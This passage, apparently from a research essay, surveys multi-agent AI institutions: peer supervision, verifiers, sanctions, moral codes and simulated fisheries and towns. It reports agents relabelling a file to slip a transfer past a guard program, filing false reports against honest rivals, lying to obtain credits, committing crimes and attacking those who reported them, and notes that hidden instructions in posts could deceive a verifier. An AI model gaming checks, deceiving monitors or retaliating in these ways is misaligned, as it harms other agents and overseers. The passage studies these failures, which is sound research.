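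The same experiment shows how an institution can fail because of its records. A guard program meant to block forbidden transfers let 22 through, all in the 96 runs where an agent could change the file's label. In one of those runs, the agent relabelled the file, and the guard let the transfer through because the new label permitted it. A guard that checked the original permission let none through. It blocked attempts in 51 of its 384 runs, and in 44 of those the agent went on to finish the task properly.

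Agents can also exploit a penalty without breaking any rule. In the game in *Institutional Red-Teaming* (Chen, 2026), three agents must together contribute enough to reach a target, and a rule decides who is eliminated if they fall short. When the rule eliminated the poorest agent, the others often held back and let it be eliminated. This happened in 30 to 87 per cent of games, depending on the model. With GPT-5.1, stating in the rule who would bear the loss raised such eliminations from 22 to 81 per cent in a one-round game with identical payoffs. No rule was safest for all seven models tested, so an institution that works with one population of agents may fail when their owners switch to another model.

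In *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, a position paper presented at a workshop of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues call for testing models together with their institutions. They argue that researchers should vary the enforcement system, the mix of agents and the ways to repair damage, as well as the model and the task. In their view, penalties need institutions that make them understandable, legitimate, proportionate and reversible, and agents don't necessarily need more punishment. Ye and Steinhardt's platform offers little of this, because it removes agents permanently whatever the offence and allows no appeals. The position paper sets out an agenda and doesn't test whether these features make agents cooperate more.

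### What a central verifier brings back

Ye and Steinhardt turned to peer supervision because a platform can't easily monitor every agent in a large, decentralised system. Yet four of their five designs rely on a central verifier. Peers reduce the verifier's work, because it reads only the records of accused agents, whereas an Oracle has to monitor everyone all the time. Checking was easy in the simulated market, where it took only production figures and some arithmetic. In a real market, someone would have to test earphones to find out whether they run for twelve hours.

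A central verifier is also a single point of failure. The reputation scores depend on its decisions about which reports are valid, so its mistakes carry over into the scores. Suppose a seller makes false claims that the verifier can't recognise, and a newcomer correctly reports the seller three times. If the verifier rejects all three reports, the escalating rule cuts the newcomer's score from 0.67 to 0.095, and the platform would then need seven accusations from the newcomer to trigger one check.

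Whoever can deceive the verifier once can probably do it again. A seller might hide instructions to the verifier in its posts, an attack Ye and Steinhardt did not test. Agents can also learn from a public manifest how close to the limit they can go. Keeping the thresholds secret would make this harder, but it would also prevent honest agents and outside auditors from checking the rules themselves. Cosmos Institute's *of swarms and sand gods* argues for institutional design on the ground that trusting one agent's inner values is like trusting a single benevolent king. That objection applies equally to a verifier whose rulings nobody can challenge.

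A human moderator could hear challenges, but Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) warns that existing institutions assume human-speed oversight is enough, which it may not be when agents interact in large numbers. Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, proposes automated institutions that record the reasons for each decision and let independent reviewers overturn it. The reviewers should come from different owners, run on different models where possible, and give their verdicts before seeing one another's. Because owners can copy or replace their agents, Törnberg would also hold an identifiable person or organisation accountable for each agent. These safeguards make it harder for one faulty or biased judge to control the outcome. But each additional reviewer reduces the savings that peer supervision was supposed to bring, and reviewers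 who share the original judge's bias would repeat its mistake.

Agents might instead check accusations themselves. In another test of their gossip system, Zhu and colleagues added two agents that never helped anyone, praised each other and falsely criticized the rest. With most models, the honest agents still earned more than this pair. The more capable models compared reports in the public log and discounted the invented ones. The test used only two attackers, though, and a larger group could fill the log with false reports that support one another.

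Alechina, Halpern and colleagues designed a system for open communities such as Wikipedia that rewards peers for judging one another's contributions. Whether a contribution breaks a norm is often a matter of opinion in these communities, so the system treats it as a violation if most members would reject it. Members earn tokens for monitoring through peer prediction, a method that rewards each judge according to how its verdict compares with those of others. This gives members a reason to monitor and doesn't require a central authority that knows the right answer. But agents that run on the same model may agree because they share the same error, and colluding judges could collect tokens by confirming one another's false verdicts.

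## Which features of human moral codes carry over to AI agents?

All these designs start from rules somebody has already written, such as the advertising standards in Ye and Steinhardt's simulation, but human groups mostly worked out their own moral rules. If those rules solve problems that arise wherever individuals live and trade together, AI agents with the same problems might arrive at similar rules. Rules that solve problems only people have would be less likely to carry over.

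### Morality as rules for cooperation

The anthropologist Oliver Scott Curry argues that people's moral rules, whether they come from biology or culture, solve recurring problems of cooperation. *Trust and Cooperation* lists seven such problems, which Curry and colleagues took from evolutionary biology and game theory, and the kind of morality that corresponds to each.

| Problem | Kind of morality |
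|---|---|
| Sharing resources with relatives | Family values |
| Coordinating for mutual advantage | Group loyalty |
| Exchanging help or goods | Reciprocity |
| Settling conflicts by showing strength | Bravery |
| Settling conflicts by giving way | Respect |
| Dividing a disputed resource | Fairness |
| Recognising who already holds something | Property rights |

Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse searched ethnographers' records of 60 societies for these kinds of behaviour. In 961 of 962 cases, the people described thought the behaviour good. The exception came from Chuuk in Micronesia, where someone who stole openly could win admiration for fearing nobody. In that case, respect for property had been overridden by bravery, which is also one of these kinds of behaviour.

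This is good evidence that people everywhere approve of cooperation, but not that morality consists only of cooperation. The researchers looked only for the seven kinds of behaviour, so they could not have found other kinds of moral rules. *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment* notes that the theory neglects disgust. The rival Moral Foundations Theory includes purity as a domain, and *Separate and unequal* lists its other five as care, equality, proportionality, loyalty and authority. Purity rules may partly protect people from disease, and AI agents have no bodies to protect. Agents trained on human writing might still reproduce these rules, and punishment could then sustain them, as it can sustain almost any rule.

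### A contract among agents

Hutchins (2024) argues in *Morality as Cooperation Part II*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, that AI agents could derive a moral code without copying ours. Hutchins imagines agents that have different goals, mostly act selfishly and can negotiate with one another. Their payoffs broadly resemble the prisoner's dilemma, and cooperation brings them things that help with almost any goal, such as money or computing power. A moral code restricts what an agent may do but leaves it free to choose its own goal. For example, an agent that wants profit and one that wants biodiversity can both follow a rule against theft.

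Agents work out such rules in three steps. For example, a seller might lose customers to a rival's false claim about battery life. The seller first judges that the claim is bad for itself. It then generalises to a simple rule that false claims about products are bad. Finally, it asks what would happen if every agent were free to make them. If that would hinder agents in general, making false claims is wrong for everyone, including the seller.

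The agents will disagree about details, so they have to bargain. Each accepts the common code if cooperation is worth more to it than the freedom it gives up. Hutchins expects the resulting code to include freedom to pursue one's own goals, bans on harm and theft, a commitment to honesty, and respect for authority where a group has a hierarchy. The code must also require agents to detect and punish violations, because free riders would exploit a code without enforcement. It should be short, since every rule takes effort to follow and enforce, and thought experiments are easy to get wrong.

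Some agents may have no reason to agree to a social contract. *Cooperation Un-Veiled* (Slate Star Codex, 2014) gives the example of a king who gains by oppressing others and whom almost nobody can oppress in return. The terms of such a contract reflect the bargaining power of those who make it, so an agent that does not need the others can demand better terms or stay out.

A. Nobody, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that humans evolved morality because they needed one another to survive, whereas AI systems will be built to complete tasks efficiently. On this view, a system could understand ethics perfectly and ignore it, and competition would favour systems with fewer scruples. Hutchins's argument partly withstands this objection because it requires only self-interest, not an evolved conscience. But a self-interested agent has no reason to obey a rule when it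 can profit from breaking it and escape the consequences.

Hutchins proposes testing moral codes by simulation. Researchers would write each group's code in a formal language, train the members to pursue their own goals under it, and let the codes of successful groups evolve. The agents would look for loopholes while the codes slowly changed to close them. This would show which codes help a group prosper, but not whether those codes are fair, since a cartel can also prosper. The Centre for Human Progress' research project *Teaching AI Agents to Cooperate* (2026) therefore plans to judge the norms that agents settle on against explicit standards of fairness.

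### "What if everybody did that?"

The last of Hutchins's three steps comes from Immanuel Kant, who held that people should act only on principles they could want everyone to follow. Psychologists call the everyday version universalisation. In *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, Sydney Levine and colleagues describe it as judging an act by what would happen if everybody felt free to do the same. In one story they gave participants, a lake can withstand a few people using a powerful new fishing hook, but not many. Participants judged a villager more harshly for using the hook if many others also wanted to use it, even though no one else actually would.

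Whether an act passes the test can depend on how one describes it. "Sellers may lie" fails, but "a seller with one item left may lie" might pass, because so few sellers would be in that position. Hutchins limits such narrow exceptions by requiring simple rules that other agents can check.

In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) tested universalisation on language models with a simulation called GovSim. In its best-known version, five agents fish a lake that holds up to 100 tons. Each month they choose their catches privately, then see what everyone took and talk about it. The remaining fish then double, up to the 100-ton limit, so the agents can take 10 tons each from a full lake every month. If fewer than 5 tons remain, the fishery collapses. Two other versions, with sheep on a pasture and factories on a river, use the same arithmetic.

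Most of the 15 models never kept a resource going for the full 12 months. The best, GPT-4o, did so in 53 per cent of runs. This fell to 33 per cent when a newcomer that acted only for its own profit joined. The researchers also tried adding a sentence to each agent's memory, warning that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount. With this warning, the resource lasted four months longer on average.

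These models are now old. Besides raising a moral question, the sentence gave the agents the sustainable limit, which many of them could not work out. In separate tests, models that were better at such calculations kept the resource going for longer.

*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) strengthens this doubt with a replication that ran the fishery three times for each model. With the extra sentence, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini went from collapsing after one month to lasting all 12. GPT-4o had already lasted 12 months without overfishing, yet the sentence raised its average catch per agent from 71 to 116 tons. An appeal to restraint should not make a cautious agent catch more, but knowing the limit would. Researchers could separate the two effects by asking the question without giving the limit.

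Agents also used the argument on one another. In a mixed group, a GPT-4o mini agent took 20 tons in the first month. A DeepSeek-V3 agent replied that the fish stock would shrink if everyone increased their catch, and the GPT-4o mini agent cut its catch to a sustainable level. One GPT-4o mini agent in a group with four DeepSeek agents did not endanger the fishery, but when three were grouped with two DeepSeek agents, it collapsed in the first month, before any of the agents could talk. A well-behaved majority was not always enough, since groups of four GPT-4 Turbo agents and one GPT-4o mini agent lasted less than four months on average.

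Curvo and colleagues then replaced the fish with household rubbish that the agents had to clear, keeping the arithmetic the same. Most models that had failed at fishing now succeeded, and some discussed taking turns, which they had never done with the fish. They may have picked up the idea from what people write about chores. Either way, their cooperation depended on more than the arithmetic.

Later work has not found a simple link between intelligence and restraint. Besides the public goods games in which reasoning models contributed little, *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) cites experiments in which capable models failed to coordinate even when doing so required no sacrifice.

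### Building the question into an agent

Developers might instead make an agent care about the answer. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) describes fine-tuning GPT-4o to imitate "homo moralis", an imaginary player from economics. This player weighs its own payoff against the payoff it would get if the other player copied its action. If κ is the weight on the second consideration, the value of action x against action y is

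(1 − κ) × payoff(x, y) + κ × payoff(x, x).

For the two sellers in the opening table, lying to an honest rival is worth 5(1 − κ) + κ, or 5 − 4κ, and honesty is worth 3, so honesty is better if κ is above one half. Against a liar, honesty is worth 3κ and lying is worth 1, so honesty is better if κ is above one third. A seller that gives the question more than half the weight is therefore honest whatever its rival does, but a lying rival can exploit it.

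*Kant-Q* (2026) builds universalisation into reinforcement learning by having the program learn a single action for all agents. In a version of the GovSim fishery, every agent then caught 120 tons over the year, the most that five agents can each take sustainably. Ordinary learners with a shared team reward caught 113 tons on average without fishing out the lake, but they divided the catch unequally.

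Copies of one model may not need special training to act alike. If they all see the same situation, a copy that asks "what if everybody did that?" can be predicting what the others will do. Acting alike helps when all the copies should do the same thing, but it causes trouble when they must divide a task. In *Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026), two copies of a model had to collect eight balls without communicating. If both chose the same ball, neither got it. With randomness switched off, they never finished in time, because after each collision they both changed their choices in the same way. Calling one of them Leader and the other Follower did not help. If they had chosen at random, they would have picked different balls on the first attempt at most seven times out of eight.

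The solution was for each agent to work out a division of labour from the scene and take the part its role implied. Across Yuan and colleagues' tests of this kind, agents that reasoned this way succeeded 99.6 per cent of the time, compared with 71.1 per cent for agents that tried to predict one another. A universal rule for copies therefore often has to assign different actions to different roles.

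### Would agents accept their own rules?

A stricter test of universalisation is whether an agent still supports its rule when the rule harms it. Hutchins doubted in 2024 that language models could negotiate a moral code. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) had agents in a GovSim fishery write laws as short programs and vote on them. Laws that passed ran automatically in later rounds and could limit catches, move savings between agents or expel a member. Each agent needed seven units of fish a round to survive.

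Agents sometimes wrote impersonal rules for expelling a member and learned only from a preview whom the rule would expel. With seven of the eight models, agents did not accept their own rule as one for everyone, and supported it less often when it would expel them than when it would expel someone else. Qwen 3.5 122B voted for its own rules 85 per cent of the time when they expelled another agent and 3 per cent when they expelled itself.

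Voters were more willing to expel somebody when they did not know who it would be. In a controlled comparison, the same law won 8 per cent of votes when the preview named the victim and 55 per cent when the expulsion would happen later. Showing voters the full program did not close the gap, although most then described the expulsion in their own words. Philosophers have long recommended choosing rules without knowing one's own position because it makes people impartial, but here it also made a harsh law easier to pass.

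### When are such rules needed?

In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume argued that rules of justice are useful only under certain conditions, which philosophers now call the circumstances of justice. If everything were as plentiful as air, or everyone were perfectly generous, nobody would need property. In a famine or a shipwreck, people would stop respecting it. He added that we would owe kindness, but not justice, to creatures too weak to make us feel their resentment.

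The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart extended the list in *The Concept of Law* (1961). He named five facts about people that, together with their desire to survive, explain why lasting legal and moral systems share certain rules.

People are vulnerable, so every society restricts violence. Hart remarked that creatures with impenetrable shells might not need to. An agent with a backup is closer to such a creature, because deleting one copy destroys little except its unsaved data. Other agents can still get it banned, steal its passwords or slip instructions into what it reads. Such instructions can turn the agent against its owner while it keeps working. Agents therefore need rules against tampering more than they need rules against killing.

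Of Hart's five facts, rough equality is the least likely to hold among AI agents. Human beings are roughly equal in strength, and even the strongest must sleep. *Morality as Cooperation Part III*, Hutchins's sequel, similarly notes that a few weaker rivals can together bring down a dominant male. Agents don't sleep, and their power depends on money and computing, which can differ a thousandfold. Two agents on the same model may be equally clever, but an owner who runs a thousand of them can outvote and outspend an owner who runs one. GovSim gave all agents equal rights to the fish. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) drops this assumption and lets one agent, like a king with no reason to sign a contract, take everything left in the pool.

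Altruism is limited among agents that work for different owners. A model may have learned to be helpful, but a purchasing agent that is generous to every supplier wastes its owner's money. Copies that share an owner and a goal may have no conflict of interest. They would still need conventions for dividing work, as Yuan and colleagues' agents did, but few sanctions against selfishness.

Resources are limited too. Agents compete for computing time, money and customers' attention, which stay scarce because owners can copy more agents whenever supplies grow. Rehm's experiment fits Hume's view of what extreme scarcity does to rules. When the lake could feed all five agents, letting them make laws raised the share of runs completed without starvation from 52.5 to 75 per cent. This gain could be due to chance once one allows for the number of comparisons. When the lake shrank until fishing alone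 could not feed everyone under any law, the share rose only from zero to 2.5 per cent. With a reserve of 100 units to share out, 27.5 per cent of the groups avoided starvation, nearly all of them without expelling anyone.

Finally, people have limited understanding and strength of will. Hart thought sanctions were necessary to stop those who would not obey voluntarily from exploiting those who would. Agents also misjudge consequences, as the early GovSim models did, and can give way under pressure. Developers may correct such faults, but an upgrade can also introduce new ones that other agents don't know about. When a rule is simple, a system can apply it without relying on agents' willpower. For example, an agent that votes for one of Rehm's catch limits does not have to resist temptation later, because the program applies the limit.

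### Does a sanction matter to an AI?

Sanctions work on people partly because people need food, safety and company. Language models have no such needs. *In Search of Machine Normativity*, by Anagnou and Salge, argues that models only act as if something matters to them.

A prompt can give an agent a stake in avoiding sanctions. An advertising agent instructed to win votes has a reason to avoid a ban, because a banned agent gets no votes. The designer knows the agent's goal and can choose a penalty that threatens it. But the stake lasts only as long as the instruction remains in the model's context.

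Emulated stakes come from training, so they persist across tasks. A model first trains on human writing, where it picks up patterns such as going along with a group. During fine-tuning, people reward answers they like, and the model may keep giving answers aimed at pleasing them long after the rewards stop. Nobody chose these stakes, so developers discover them only after training.

Anagnou and Salge cite several signs of emulated stakes. Models conform to a majority without being told to, though fine-tuning sharply reduces this in some models. In a study by Laurito and colleagues, models choosing between product descriptions, abstracts or film summaries preferred AI-written ones more often than people did. A less conclusive sign comes from Masumori and Ikegami, who told simulated agents only that they would die if their energy ran out. When a task required crossing a deadly zone, GPT-4o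 and several other models carried it out 33 per cent of the time.

An inherited stake need not suit the model's situation. Human concern for reputation developed where reputation had consequences, but a model may defer to others when nobody can reward or punish it. Such stakes can also be fragile. In Rehm's experiment, changing one sentence of the prompt could raise agents' approval of their own expulsion from 2.5 to 91 per cent. Threatening to exclude an agent would be a poor deterrent if its attitude to exclusion changes so easily.

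An agent may apologise after a sanction and then carry on as before, so what it writes is weak evidence that the sanction mattered. To test whether it did, Anagnou and Salge suggest making the sanction harsher and watching what the agent does. If only the apology changes, the sanction has not affected anything the agent acts to protect. For example, a seller that replies humbly to a complaint about its battery claim, then repeats the claim in its next post, has learned only how to answer complaints.

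When a penalty also falls on an agent's owner, it matters less whether the agent itself cares, provided the owner notices and can correct the agent.

### What each rule depends on

Hume's and Hart's conditions, together with the question of stakes, help to sort familiar moral rules by how well they would carry over.

| Feature | What it depends on | Among AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | Others can check claims and remember who lied | Carries over well |
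| Reciprocity | Partners meet again or share records | Carries over if records last |
| Property | Things are scarce and one party's use excludes another's | Carries over for money and computing time, but less for data |
| Promise-keeping | Whoever made the promise can still be held to it | Needs an owner or a program behind it |
| Proportionate punishment | Others can tell how much a penalty costs the offender | Needs new measures |
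| Forgiveness | Offences can be mistakes, and offenders can change | Carries over, with different evidence |
| Guilt | Wrongdoing has an inner cost even when nobody is watching | Uncertain |
| Loyalty | Members share the fate of their group | Depends on who shares an owner or a goal |

A thief who copies a file leaves the original behind, but the owner may still lose the data's secrecy or the chance to sell it. Rules about data among agents will therefore look more like rules on confidentiality and licensing than rules against taking someone's tools.

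People who accept a promise assume that whoever made it will be around to keep it. If an agent promises delivery next month, its owner may pause it, erase its memory or replace its model before then. The buyer therefore needs a promise that binds the owner, or a program that holds the payment until the goods arrive. A program can check a payment or a date more easily than the quality of a report, so agents will still have to rely on trust for much of their work.

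Copying also makes it harder to set proportionate punishments, because banning one agent barely reduces its owner's income if 999 copies keep trading. A year's suspension might not matter to the agent, which may not experience the wait, but might matter a great deal to an owner who depends on its earnings. A proportionate penalty has to account for how many copies the owner runs and what the owner gained from the offence.

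Forgiveness is useful where honest mistakes are common, because members of a group who never forgive soon run out of partners. People look for remorse and good behaviour over time when deciding whether to forgive someone, but there may be better evidence for an agent. Others have grounds to deal with it again if its owner has changed the instruction that caused the offence and it behaves well when they recreate the situation. If nothing has changed, waiting makes little difference, since the same model in the same situation will probably do the same thing.

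Guilt is useful to human groups because it can restrain people when nobody is watching and lead them to make amends. A model can easily write a convincing expression of guilt, so others learn very little from it. Training might produce the useful part, a disposition to report and repair one's own violations. To test for this disposition, researchers would have to check whether agents report and repair their violations when they have no reason to expect detection.

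Loyalty is the hardest feature to carry over to AI agents. Human loyalty goes first to relatives and then to groups whose members succeed or fail together. Copies of a model resemble relatives, but they may work for rival owners, and one can prosper while another is shut down. An agent on a marketplace might be loyal to its owner, to its fellow agents or to other copies of its model, and these loyalties can conflict. Laurito and colleagues found that models prefer AI-written text, which suggests that they could favour other AIs without being asked to.

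## What goes wrong when participants are immature or badly specified?

The rules that carry over to AI agents still need members who understand them, lose something by breaking them, and behave fairly consistently across situations. The seller that overstates its earphones' battery life may be immature, which means it can't yet read or apply the norm. For example, it may have copied the figure from a similar product's page without knowing that the group expects a source. It may have a bad goal, such as winning votes by any means, which rewards it for breaking the norm. Or its conduct may be unstable, so that it quotes the true figure when its prompt mentions advertising standards and the false one when the prompt mentions a sales target.

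Sanctions correct some of these defects better than others. A complaint that explains the mistake can teach an immature agent, if the agent can connect the complaint to what it did and keeps a record of the lesson. A penalty can restrain an agent with a bad goal if the agent loses more from the penalty than it gains from the offence. But the agent still has the goal, so it has a reason to offend when nobody is likely to notice. Unstable conduct is the hardest to correct, because a penalty in one situation may not affect what the agent does in another, so the owner has to change the agent or the platform has to limit what it can do.

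### Honest mistakes in judging

Immature agents can also do harm as enforcers. Ye and Steinhardt's agents got honest rivals removed by deliberately filing false reports, but well-meaning judges can also punish more innocent agents than guilty ones. Suppose 5 agents out of 100 break a norm, and judges recognise 90 per cent of offenders but wrongly flag 10 per cent of innocent agents. On average, they sanction 4.5 offenders and 9.5 innocent agents. About two in three sanctions fall on innocent agents, even though the judges are right about 90 per cent of all agents.

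A second judge helps a lot if the two judges' errors are independent, meaning that one judge's mistake doesn't make the other's more likely. If each judge wrongly flags an innocent agent 10 per cent of the time, two independent judges both flag the same innocent agent only 1 per cent of the time (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01).

| Who must flag an agent | Offenders sanctioned | Innocent agents sanctioned | Share of sanctions that are wrong |
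|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 4.5 | 9.5 | 68% |
| Two judges out of two | 4.05 | 0.95 | 19% |
| Two judges out of three | 4.86 | 2.66 | 35% |
| Three judges out of three | 3.65 | 0.10 | 3% |

Requiring two judges to agree lets slightly more offenders escape. A majority of three catches more offenders than a single judge does and still prevents most of the mistakes.

When offences are rare, a larger share of sanctions are wrong. If one agent in 100 breaks the norm, a single judge that catches 90 per cent of offenders and wrongly flags 10 per cent of innocent agents will be wrong in 11 of every 12 sanctions on average. El and Zou's trained Llama model misdescribed the product in 2.6 per cent of its pitches. If a judge with the same error rates reviewed those pitches, about four in five of its complaints would be about accurate ones.

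In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) used a language model to look for lies in simulated towns of AI agents. In three of the towns, it flagged 52 statements as deception. The towns' records confirmed 21 of these flags, contradicted 14 and could not settle 17. Some of the wrong flags were for statements by agents that had truthfully reported a theft or an arson, so a platform that acted on them would have punished agents for reporting crimes. In a fourth town, none of the model's 29 flags proved false.

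Copies of one model are not independent judges. If a second copy sees the same evidence and always gives the same verdict as the first, 68 per cent of sanctions are still wrong. If it repeats the first judge's verdict half the time and judges independently otherwise, requiring both to agree leads to sanctions against 4.3 offenders and 5.2 innocent agents, so 55 per cent of sanctions are wrong.

*Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, shows how two agents can share a mistake. For two weeks in February 2026, twenty researchers tried to mislead agents that had memory, email accounts and access to the chat platform Discord. One researcher posed as the owner of two agents, Doug and Mira, and emailed them a warning that an impostor had taken over the owner's Discord account. Both agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, rightly dismissed the email as a trick. But they confirmed this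 by asking the Discord account, and an impostor in control of the account would have given the same answer. The two agents then treated their agreement as further support.

This single case can't show that the shared model caused the mistake, since different models might have made it too. Using different models, as Törnberg recommends for reviewers, should still make shared errors less likely, especially if the judges look at different evidence. In the earphone dispute, one judge could read the product page while another looked for an independent test.

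### Blame or training

P. F. Strawson's *Freedom and Resentment* (1962) distinguishes two reasons for not blaming someone. People excuse an ordinary adult who did harm by accident or through ignorance, because the act showed no ill will. They exempt young children and people with severe mental illness from blame more generally, because these people can't yet, or can't at present, take full part in relationships where people hold one another to account. Others manage, treat or teach them instead of resenting them. Parents both manage a child and hold the child to account, and gradually do more of the second as the child's understanding grows.

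Strawson was writing about resentment and gratitude, which agents may not have, but the practical distinction still applies. A competent seller that relied on a manufacturer's false data sheet has an excuse, and should only have to correct its post. A seller that can't tell a sourced claim from an unsourced one needs training, and fining it repeatedly would achieve little. The platform can remove the false claim in either case, since protecting buyers doesn't depend on whether the seller deserves blame. The platform can also hold the owner responsible for releasing an agent that wasn't ready.

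A period of supervision would let an immature agent practise without doing much harm. It could trade only in small amounts, and its accusations would go to a supervisor before the platform acted on them. When it broke a norm or accused an innocent agent, the supervisor would explain the mistake to the agent and tell its owner instead of imposing a penalty. After passing tests on unfamiliar cases, the agent would gain full powers and become liable to ordinary penalties. Some tests should give it no reason to think anyone is watching. Owners might call an agent immature just to avoid penalties, so it should be exempt only while its powers are restricted.

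The tests would have to be long. To be 95 per cent confident that an agent wrongly flags fewer than 1 per cent of innocent agents, a supervisor would have to watch it judge 299 innocent agents in a row without a mistake. Identical copies could share the result, so an owner would need to pay for the test only once. But the agent would have to retake the test if its model or instructions changed.

The agent also has to retain what it learns. In another case from Shapira and colleagues, a researcher separately asked Doug and Mira to move a file. Doug refused and Mira complied. When the two agents posted summaries of their work in a shared channel, Doug warned Mira that the researcher was probing their systems. Mira agreed and said it would refuse such requests in future. Doug had corrected a peer by argument, without being told to. But the researchers found no lasting entry about the new policy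 in Mira's memory files, so Mira may not have followed it later.

### Learning from disapproval

One proposal in machine ethics, the study of how artificial agents should behave, is to make AI systems sensitive to people's disapproval, so that developers would not have to write down every human value in advance. A system would learn to recognise disapproval from tone of voice, expressions and posture, and its goal would include avoiding that disapproval. It would gradually learn which actions people object to in which situations, and avoid them before anyone complained.

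The comparison is with children, who respond to an approving or forbidding tone long before they can understand the reason for a rule. Critical reasoning comes later, both in human development and in the proposal. A system that is good at reading people could use that skill to exploit them, so disapproval also has to influence what it chooses to do.

The proposal describes several ways this could go wrong. A system that yields to any disapproval gives a single user too much power over it. Some groups, and even whole societies, approve of things they shouldn't, and the system would learn to do the same. People who express their feelings loudly could have more influence than quieter people, and jokes or insincere reactions could mislead the system. A customer service system should probably give disapproval a different weight than a peacekeeping robot should. The proposal suggests that the likely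 disapproval of the wider public should override pressure from one person, and that the system should consult an imagined audience when nobody is present. But it would have to learn that audience's views from the same imperfect reactions.

One of Shapira and colleagues' cases shows how a single person can exploit this sensitivity. An agent called Ash had named six researchers in a public post without their consent. When one of them complained, Ash apologised and offered to remove the name. The researcher rejected this and each later offer as inadequate. Ash then deleted researchers' names from its memory files and agreed to leave the server. It said more than a dozen times that it would stop responding, but kept replying to anyone who addressed it.

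The complaint was justified, but Ash had no way to judge when it had made enough amends. It did refuse to delete its whole memory, and it agreed to stay as soon as its owner intervened. Ash's model had not received the proposed training in social sensitivity. The researchers suspect that ordinary training, which rewards models for being helpful and responding to distress, made Ash easy to exploit. Agents that punish one another need a limit on what an accuser can demand, such as a fixed penalty for each offence.

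### Goals that reward the offence

An agent can learn to break a norm even if nobody intends to reward breaking it. El and Zou trained sales models on the pitches that simulated customers preferred. A second method also trained the models to predict the customers' comments. The customers couldn't check the claims, so an invented detail that made a product more attractive could only help. For example, one product page for a watch case didn't mention the material, but a model trained with the second method described the case as soft, flexible silicone.

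The training also made pitches more persuasive to real people. They preferred descriptions from the Llama model trained with the second method to those from the untrained model in 520 of 925 comparisons. In an election task, the same training raised the share of Llama's campaign messages containing disinformation from 5.08 to 6.41 per cent.

The harm also depended on the audience. When El and Zou described the simulated people by age, income and similar facts instead of by short biographies, false product claims and populist rhetoric still increased on average, but election disinformation did not, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. Competing for approval therefore puts honesty at risk, but it doesn't make every kind of misconduct more common.

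If customers or rival agents could detect invented details and vote against them, the same training would make the model more honest. A sanction after training has a weaker effect. It can give the agent a reason to be careful, but the agent keeps the habits it learned unless its owner retrains it.

### Order and crime in simulated towns

The five towns where Akkil and colleagues looked for lies each began with ten agents and were meant to run for 15 days. Four towns used a different model each, and the fifth used all four. The agents had roles such as scientist or conflict mediator, could vote on laws, and had to keep up their energy to survive. Their instructions and the town's constitution banned theft, violence, arson and deception. Agents could file complaints at a police station, but the complaints had no effect. The table shows the researchers' crime counts, taken from a statement quoted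 by IFLScience.

| Model in the town | Crimes | Agents alive at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 |
| All four | 352 | 3 |

The researchers' paper gives a lower count of 237 for the mixed town. The Grok agents all died within four days. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, examined the published logs and concluded that the agents had run out of energy, so crime was probably not the cause. The GPT-5-mini agents broke almost no rules but still died because they failed to look after themselves, which is closer to immaturity than to a bad goal.

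The Claude agents kept order without any enforcement. They cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98 per cent of them in favour, and added 32 articles to their constitution. But they also told the most confirmed lies, which a count of crimes alone would not have shown. In 18 cases, an agent begged others for credits and claimed to have none left when the records showed that it still had some.

Each row of the table describes one run, but Akkil and colleagues report that repeated runs followed the same general pattern. They chose cheaper models rather than each company's best, so the table is not a ranking of companies.

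Hyland-Wood and colleagues then rebuilt the town with a newer Grok model and added punishment. In one version, a reported crime led to a sanction about as often as police in New South Wales take legal action over such crimes. In another, each accurate report was confirmed using a signed record of every action. One agent, Anchor, had the instruction to "manufacture productive conflict" in its profile. The table shows the total crimes across five runs of each version.

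| | No punishment | Uncertain proof | Signed record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crimes by Anchor | 152 | 249 | 251 |
| Crimes by the other nine agents | 39 | 18 | 9 |

The other nine agents committed fewer crimes when punishment was possible, while Anchor committed more. Agents reported only about a tenth of crimes in the two versions with punishment, because they had to walk to the police station to do so. The other nine may therefore have responded mainly to their prompts, which warned them about punishment. The runs also varied a lot, so Anchor's increase may be due to chance.

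When agents could report from anywhere, they reported about a third of crimes. One agent, Anchor, received 54 of the 57 sanctions. After half of all sanctions, the sanctioned agent committed another crime within about an hour of simulated time. Anchor and other offenders also attacked agents that had reported them.

This result leaves open whether penalties can restrain such an agent, because crime still brought a net gain on average. An act of intimidation earned 80 points of influence, and the offender lost 210 if a report was proven. With only a third of crimes reported, the expected loss was about 70 points even if every report was proven. The penalty would have had to exceed about 240 points to make intimidation a losing choice. But a larger penalty might not have helped. Crime did not clearly fall when the researchers made influence worthless, and in its written reasoning Anchor treated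 being reported as more of the conflict that its profile prescribed.

The offences stopped when the system blocked the four criminal actions. In five runs, it blocked 37 attempts, 36 of them by Anchor. Hyland-Wood and colleagues were testing a system they had designed, but a blocked action can't succeed whatever the agent's goal is. Rewriting Anchor's profile would have been another obvious remedy, but only its owner could have done that.

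### Conduct that changes with the situation

Results from the mixed town suggest that the same model can behave differently when it is placed with other models. Crimes made up 4.6 per cent of the Grok agents' actions in their own town, but 0.4 per cent in the mixed one. For the Gemini agents, the rates were 5.3 and 4.2 per cent. The Claude agents committed no crimes in their own town and three in 8,168 actions (0.04 per cent) in the mixed one, which is too few to show much.

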